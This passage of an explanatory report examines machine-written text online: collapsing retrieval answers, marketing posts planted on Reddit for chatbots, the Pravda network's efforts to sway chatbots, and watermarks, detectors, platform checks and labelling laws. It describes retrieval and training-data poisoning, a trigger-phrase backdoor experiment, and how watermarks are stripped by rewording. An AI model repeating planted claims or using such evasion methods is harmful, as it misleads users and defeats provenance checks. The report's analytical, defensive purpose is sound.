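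With retrieval, a model may read pages based on its own earlier answers. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens then. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering with the help of retrieved text. The researchers, who work at Graphite, used 1,019 questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", and went through these steps:

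1. They collected at least five pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had actually cited for the question.
2. A model answered the question ten times from those pages.
3. The model expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer.
4. The articles joined or replaced the original pages.
5. The model answered ten more times from the new set of sources, and the cycle repeated.

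In one version of the simulation, ten new articles replaced all the sources in every round. In another, one new article replaced one original page per round. In the most realistic version, each new article joined a growing pool, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages. The simulation put nothing on the real web and did not retrain the model.

Druck and Smith counted answers to a comparison question as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same people, products or places. For other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, every pair of answers they checked had to be paraphrases of each other. By these definitions, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In the largest experiment, which used the search version with GPT-5.2, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%. Answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed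 in most cases.

The Twitch question shows how the variety disappears. At first, the streamer xQc appeared in half of the ten answers and Squeezie in two. After five rounds, all the answers named the same people, including xQc but not Ninja, whom many early answers had mentioned. When the researchers ran the simulation nine times, the final answers named different streamers each time, so the final list depended partly on luck.

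Names disappear by chance faster here than in training because the samples are so small. If a streamer appears in 20% of answers and one random answer becomes an article, the article has an 80% chance of leaving that streamer out. Even among names that appeared in every answer at the start, 7 to 10% had disappeared by the end.

After the model's own article had replaced just one of the five to ten sources, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when articles had replaced every source. Models cited their own articles in 38.9% of cases where they could have, other machine-written pages in 9.4%, and human-written pages in 7.4%. Among sources that GPT-5.2 rated as equally direct, relevant and well organised, models still cited their own articles in 38.2% of cases and the original pages in 13.3%.

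Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own output, but a simpler explanation may account for some of the difference. The article is based on an answer that already combined the other sources, so it supports most of the next answer, and the model can cite it for nearly every sentence. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model cites the article for its content or its style.

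The simulations also make collapse easier than it would be on the real web. No new human pages appear, and the model's articles compete with only a few others, whereas a real page has to rank well among everything a search engine has indexed. Machine-written sources alone don't seem to make answers uniform. GPTZero's detector classed 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as wholly or partly machine-written, yet at most 7% of the comparison questions had collapsed before the model's own articles were added. The share had reached 42.7% by June, but it is unknown how many of those pages contained ChatGPT's own answer to the same question.

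Collapse in this sense is also different from error, because answers can be right or wrong whether or not they are identical. The harm is that people who ask the same question get one list where they used to get several, and some of its items may be there by chance. A journalist who asks a chatbot for the best films ever made and writes up its list in their own words also keeps the process going.

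### Marketing posts planted on Reddit

Marketers most want to influence the answers to comparison questions, because those answers recommend things to buy. 404 Media described Reddit promotion aimed at AI search tools. This promotion can look like a customer's advice. For example, one account asks for a quiet dishwasher, another praises a particular brand, and a chatbot that retrieves the thread may pass the praise on as the experience of real users.

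Druck and Smith give some idea of how much repetition this might take. For questions with ten sources, they compared the number of sources that named a product with the number of answers, out of ten, that did. Products generally appeared in more answers than sources, and the number of answers levelled off once about five sources named the product. If a company got its dishwasher into half the sources, nearly every answer might therefore name it. But products in many sources tend to be well known, and the model may have recommended them anyway because of what it learned in training. A direct test would give a chatbot the same sources with and without the planted thread.

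Even if Reddit deletes the thread, the recommendation could already be in a training set, because crawlers may have copied the page.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network republishes material from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, rather than producing its own. People may therefore have written much of its text, but a chatbot can retrieve a planted page whether a person or an AI wrote it.

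In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aimed to influence AI models rather than human readers (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2%, and gave no clear verdict in 18.2% (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*).

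Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full list of prompts, had chosen obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and hadn't distinguished claims that chatbots repeated from claims that they flagged as false. The last objection doesn't fit The Decoder's breakdown, which lists the two separately.

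In April 2025, researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. All 34 citations came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. None came from the three prompts about well-known claims that journalists had widely debunked. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite such sites because of "data voids", topics on which good sources are scarce. They found little evidence of successful manipulation, or "grooming".

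Alyukov and colleagues' evidence supports the point about data voids, but only weakly. Three well-known claims are a small sample, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so the result may partly reflect how one product searches. Nor does the evidence show that manipulation is failing. They assume that successful grooming would affect answers on every kind of topic, but someone who invents a story about a secret laboratory also creates a topic that no reliable source has covered, and can fill that void with hundreds of copies. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, likewise argues that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

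Internal documents show that at least one Russian organisation has planned websites partly to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a company under Western sanctions. The documents include plans for sites resembling Wikipedia and for about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. The agency apparently set up at least three of the imitation encyclopedias before a hosting company blocked them. The documents do not show whether the plan worked.

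Tests in 2026 found higher rates than 5%, but they used different questions. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian propaganda outlet. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on topics selected because they had little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers.

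These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users come across such claims, because that depends on what they ask. If one question in 10,000 concerned a topic like GDI's and chatbots repeated the false claim 70% of the time, it would appear in 0.007% of all answers. People who did ask about the topic, perhaps to check a rumour they had just heard, would still have a 70% chance of getting the false claim.

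These audits mostly concern retrieval, but DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in training data. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly crawl of around 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it, but they could still be most of what it contains about an invented laboratory.

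DFRLab expects these pages to skew later models, and cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. That experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, and no other training text contradicted this behaviour. It is probably much harder to change what a model says about a war that thousands of newspapers have covered.

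DFRLab tested what the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had absorbed by giving it the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a different Russian operation, and the model couldn't reproduce their text, so a text's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model will memorise it. Continuing an article also doesn't show that a model would assert its claims, since a base model will continue a debunking just as readily. And Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared, so the test can't show whether any model has learned from them.

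## What platforms, developers and governments do about it

Developers can mark text when a model generates it, platforms can screen it when someone posts it, and builders of later training sets can choose what to collect. Most of these measures are recent, and much of the evidence that they work comes from the companies that run them. Laws in the EU, China and some US states now require some marking and labelling, though several cover images, audio and video more fully than plain text.

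### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words a model chooses. Readers can't see it, but software with the right key can test for it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes one of the first methods:

1. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The division looks random and changes at every step.
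2. The software slightly raises the probability of the green tokens, and the model then picks one as usual.
3. To test a text later, someone with the key repeats the division at every position and counts the green tokens.

If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens by someone who doesn't know the key should contain about γT green ones. The test calculates how far the actual number, G, is above that:

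z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

In the paper's example, a person's text is expected to contain 9 green tokens, but the watermarked text contains 28. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, this means the text has 36 tokens and a z-score of 7.3. The probability of getting so many green tokens by chance is less than one in 20 billion.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit a sentence, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, that number is instead derived from a key and the few preceding words, so someone with the key can check whether a text's words match the choices those numbers would have produced.

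The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* argues that watermarks make models choose less precise words. This worry is reasonable for the green-token method, which changes the probabilities of words, but less convincing for Claude, because those word choices would have been random anyway. When Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's responses, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't change significantly.

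Every watermark that works through word choice needs places where several words would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so there is no choice to mark. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, has the same limit. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's detector recognised about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but substantially fewer passages on mathematics. At the setting OpenAI used, the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

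Detection fell to 17% after someone had changed a quarter of the words. Editing does so much damage because the test at each position also depends on the tokens before it. If it depends on h preceding tokens, and an editor changes a random share r of all tokens, the share of positions that remain usable is

(1 − r)ʰ⁺¹

Changing a quarter of the tokens leaves 56% of positions usable if the test also uses the preceding token, and 24% if it uses the preceding four. Rewriting the whole text leaves no usable positions.

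A watermark also requires the developer's cooperation, because the software running the model adds it as the text is generated. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, or use that model to reword text from Claude. Bergmann (2026) writes in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* that tools for removing watermarks are widespread on the programming site GitHub. Watermarks will therefore mostly identify ordinary chatbot users, because a propaganda agency can easily avoid them.

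More AI developers are watermarking their models' text. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Bergmann. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, starting with models launched since August 2026. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU. Elsewhere, only customers who use OpenAI's models through their own software can turn the watermark on. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI held back an earlier watermark in 2024, partly because it might harm people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

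Ordinary readers can't check for any of these marks yet. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic offers its detector only to eligible organisations in a private preview. Each company's key detects only text generated by that company's models. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

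### What Reddit and LinkedIn do

Reddit allows people to post AI-written text, but each community's moderators can forbid it, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. Reddit's site-wide measures target automated accounts. On March 25, 2026, it announced a label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, and said it would ask some other accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to PPC Land (2026).

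Signals such as posting speed trigger Reddit's checks that an account is run by a human. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks are rare and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit's competitor Digg had shut down earlier that month after failing to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

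The Zurich researchers' experiment on r/changemyview accidentally tested Reddit's older defences, because the researchers knew which accounts were bots. The Washington Post (2025) reported that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holders. The other 13 accounts stayed active. A person had reviewed every comment, which may have made these accounts harder to spot than ordinary spam bots.

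In July 2026, Reddit described how it uses language models to find coordinated fake praise that its older systems had missed. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that, according to the company, it caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and exposure to spam was 20% lower than a year earlier. But Chen (2026), in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, says the 20% drop was from the previous quarter. That would be a much faster decline, since a fall of 20% every quarter would add up to 59% over a year.

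Chen also reports that Reddit blocked 23 million views of spam a day. This is an estimate, because the blocked views never happened. If it refers to those 25,000 items, each would have had to get about 920 views, which seems high for spam. None of these numbers measures how much spam the system misses. Reddit may also have caught more spam because there was more of it, although the company credits better tools.

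Volunteer moderators made over 52% of removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Marketers who plant posts for chatbots to find have adapted to removals. Shanzila Ahmed, whose agency does this, told Bloomberg that some clients had created their own subreddits and become the moderators. She also recommended posting new material regularly, so that chatbots still have something to cite when Reddit removes other posts.

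LinkedIn uses classifiers to move suspected AI comments down in the default "most relevant" view instead of deleting them, and it now notifies authors only of comments likely to interest them (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*). In LinkedIn's tests, views of "slop comments" fell by over 20%. The company presumably used its own classifiers to identify slop, so the figure wouldn't include comments they missed. Lower ranking does less harm than deletion when a classifier is wrong, but the commenter may never find out and so can't appeal.

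### Rules against machine-written text, and the people they wrongly accuse

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow restrict machine-written text. Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if someone has clearly pasted in a chatbot's output unchecked. Signs include a leftover reply to the user and references that don't exist. In March 2026, the site's editors banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for basic copyediting and translation. Stack Overflow has banned machine-written questions and answers since December 2022.

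In 2023, Stack Overflow's owners told its volunteer moderators to stop suspending people on the basis of detectors and writing style. The owners believed that many of those people had not broken the site's ban on AI-generated text. Moderators went on strike for about two months, until the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use.

Even a low error rate adds up for people who write a lot. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and its mistakes are independent, someone who writes 200 long posts has an 87% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. With an error rate of 0.01%, the chance is 2%. In practice the mistakes aren't independent. Most people may never be wrongly flagged, while someone who has an unusually formal style or learned English as a second language is flagged repeatedly.

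Wikipedia's signs of chatbot use are safer evidence, because a reference to a source that doesn't exist is a fault whether a person or a chatbot wrote the page. But a volunteer has to check whether the source exists, and people who use chatbots more carefully don't leave these signs.

Watermark tests don't rely on writing style, but they can still mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release could carry the mark when Claude has only cleaned up or translated a person's draft. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but confirms that the problem exists for translation, where Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes a post in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English will publish watermarked text, even though the ideas are their own. A negative test also doesn't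 prove that a person wrote the text, since it may come from another company's model. Writers who expect a dispute are better off keeping their drafts.

### Proving that a poster is human

Platforms can check accounts instead of trying to determine who wrote each post, but these checks can threaten anonymity. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says the aim is to confirm that a person is behind an account, "not who that person is". According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, he prefers outside services that don't share a user's real name with Reddit or the username with anyone else.

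The available methods prove different things:

| Method | What it can show | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey or Face ID on a phone | Somebody unlocked a device | Little, but one person can confirm many accounts |
| World ID, based on a scan of the iris | A person who hasn't registered before | A biometric scan, and trust in the company behind it |
| Government ID | A particular named person | Anonymity towards whoever checks the document |

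Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID and has considered World ID, a project of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Government ID is the company's least preferred option, but age-verification laws in the UK, Australia and some US states may require it.

Cryptography can ease the conflict between detecting duplicate accounts and letting people stay anonymous. A service checks once that someone is a real person who has not already enrolled, and issues a credential. When that person registers on a forum, the forum receives proof that the credential is valid and a code that is the same each time they register there but different on every other site. The forum can therefore recognise a second account without learning the person's name. People must still trust the service, and those without a suitable phone or document may be unable to get a credential.

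No method of verifying users stops them from pasting in a chatbot's answers or renting out their accounts. Verification mainly makes it more expensive to create fake supporters in large numbers. This helps against astroturfing, which depends on numbers, but does little about machine-written LinkedIn posts, many of which probably come from real members.

It makes sense for platforms to ask for proof that a user is human only when an account looks suspicious, and to accept the least revealing kind. This doesn't remove the risk for people who need anonymity. Graham and Carlon (2026) point out in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* that people also post repetitively by hand, for many reasons. An activist who posts the same appeal in 30 subreddits can look like a bot, and may have more to lose than most from an identity check. If a government document is the only way to regain access,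 some of these people will stop posting, while a bot operator with a stolen document will still get back in.

### Choosing what to collect

Developers could reduce the effect on later models by finding out where a text came from before training on it. An image, audio or video file can carry a provenance record, which is signed information about how it was made and with what software. The main standard for these records is C2PA. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the EU code's requirements for signed metadata.

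These records are of little use for plain text, because they are lost when someone copies the words into a web form. Even a signed article shows only which publisher issued it. A camera can record that it took a photograph, but there is no similar way to prove that someone typing text didn't copy it from a chatbot.

Text collected before 2022 needs no such proof. The date must come from the archive rather than the page, since anyone can backdate a generated article. But archives are losing access to newer discussions. In August 2025, Reddit blocked the Internet Archive from saving its post pages, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. The block protects content that Reddit licenses to AI companies, but future researchers will have fewer dated copies to compare with what is online.

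A developer can run a detector on recent text and either discard the flagged pages or give them less weight in training. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the crawl is machine-written, discarding the flagged pages cut that share to 9.5%. Giving them half weight would cut it only to 18%, but human pages flagged by mistake would keep some influence. Neither FineWeb's nor Olmo 3's published filtering includes such a step, and nobody has shown that it produces a better model.

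Watermarks might eventually help here, because they don't depend on a recognisable style. But a developer would need to run other companies' detectors on billions of pages. The EU's code promises groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers unlimited free access to these detectors, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) doesn't list competing developers among them.

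### What the law requires

| Law | Applies from | Does it cover plain text? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking by AI providers | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
| EU AI Act, labelling by publishers | August 2, 2026 | Only some text on matters of public interest |
| China's labelling measures | September 1, 2025 | Yes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | No, only images, audio and video |
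| California's bot law | July 1, 2019 | Yes, but only for bots used to deceive people in sales or elections |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output detectable by machines. The duty has applied to both new and older systems since December 2, 2026, when a four-month extension for older ones ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

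A voluntary code sets out how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and Bergmann lists OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI among them. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. Under the code, signatories should watermark text of more than 200 tokens (about 150 words), a threshold that excludes most comments and many posts. By February 2, 2027, they must also make their detectors work together, so that people can check a text without trying each company's tool.

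The duty to tell readers is much narrower. It covers AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Freshfields says publishers must name the responsible person and document how they organise reviews, but needn't record each one. A news site could therefore publish machine-written articles without a label even if its editor reviewed them hurriedly. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so Dan could paste a chatbot's plumbing advice into a forum in the EU without saying where he got it.

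China's rules require more but are hard to enforce for plain text. AI services must add a visible label to generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one to the metadata of files. Users who post such content must declare it. Platforms must check for the labels and mark posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so. Plain text loses the hidden label when it is copied, and users can delete the visible one, although the rules forbid this. Platforms then have to rely on users' honesty or on detectors, which can wrongly flag human writing, as they do elsewhere.

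The United States has no general federal labelling law, and state laws mostly do not cover machine-written posts. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and put hidden disclosures in generated images, audio and video. Utah requires some businesses to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, but this affects private conversations more than published text. California's older bot law is the most relevant to fake supporters, because it forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in order to influence a vote. Enforcing it requires finding the operator, which can be difficult. In Georgia's race for governor, Cyabra reported hundreds of coordinated accounts but did not identify who ran them.
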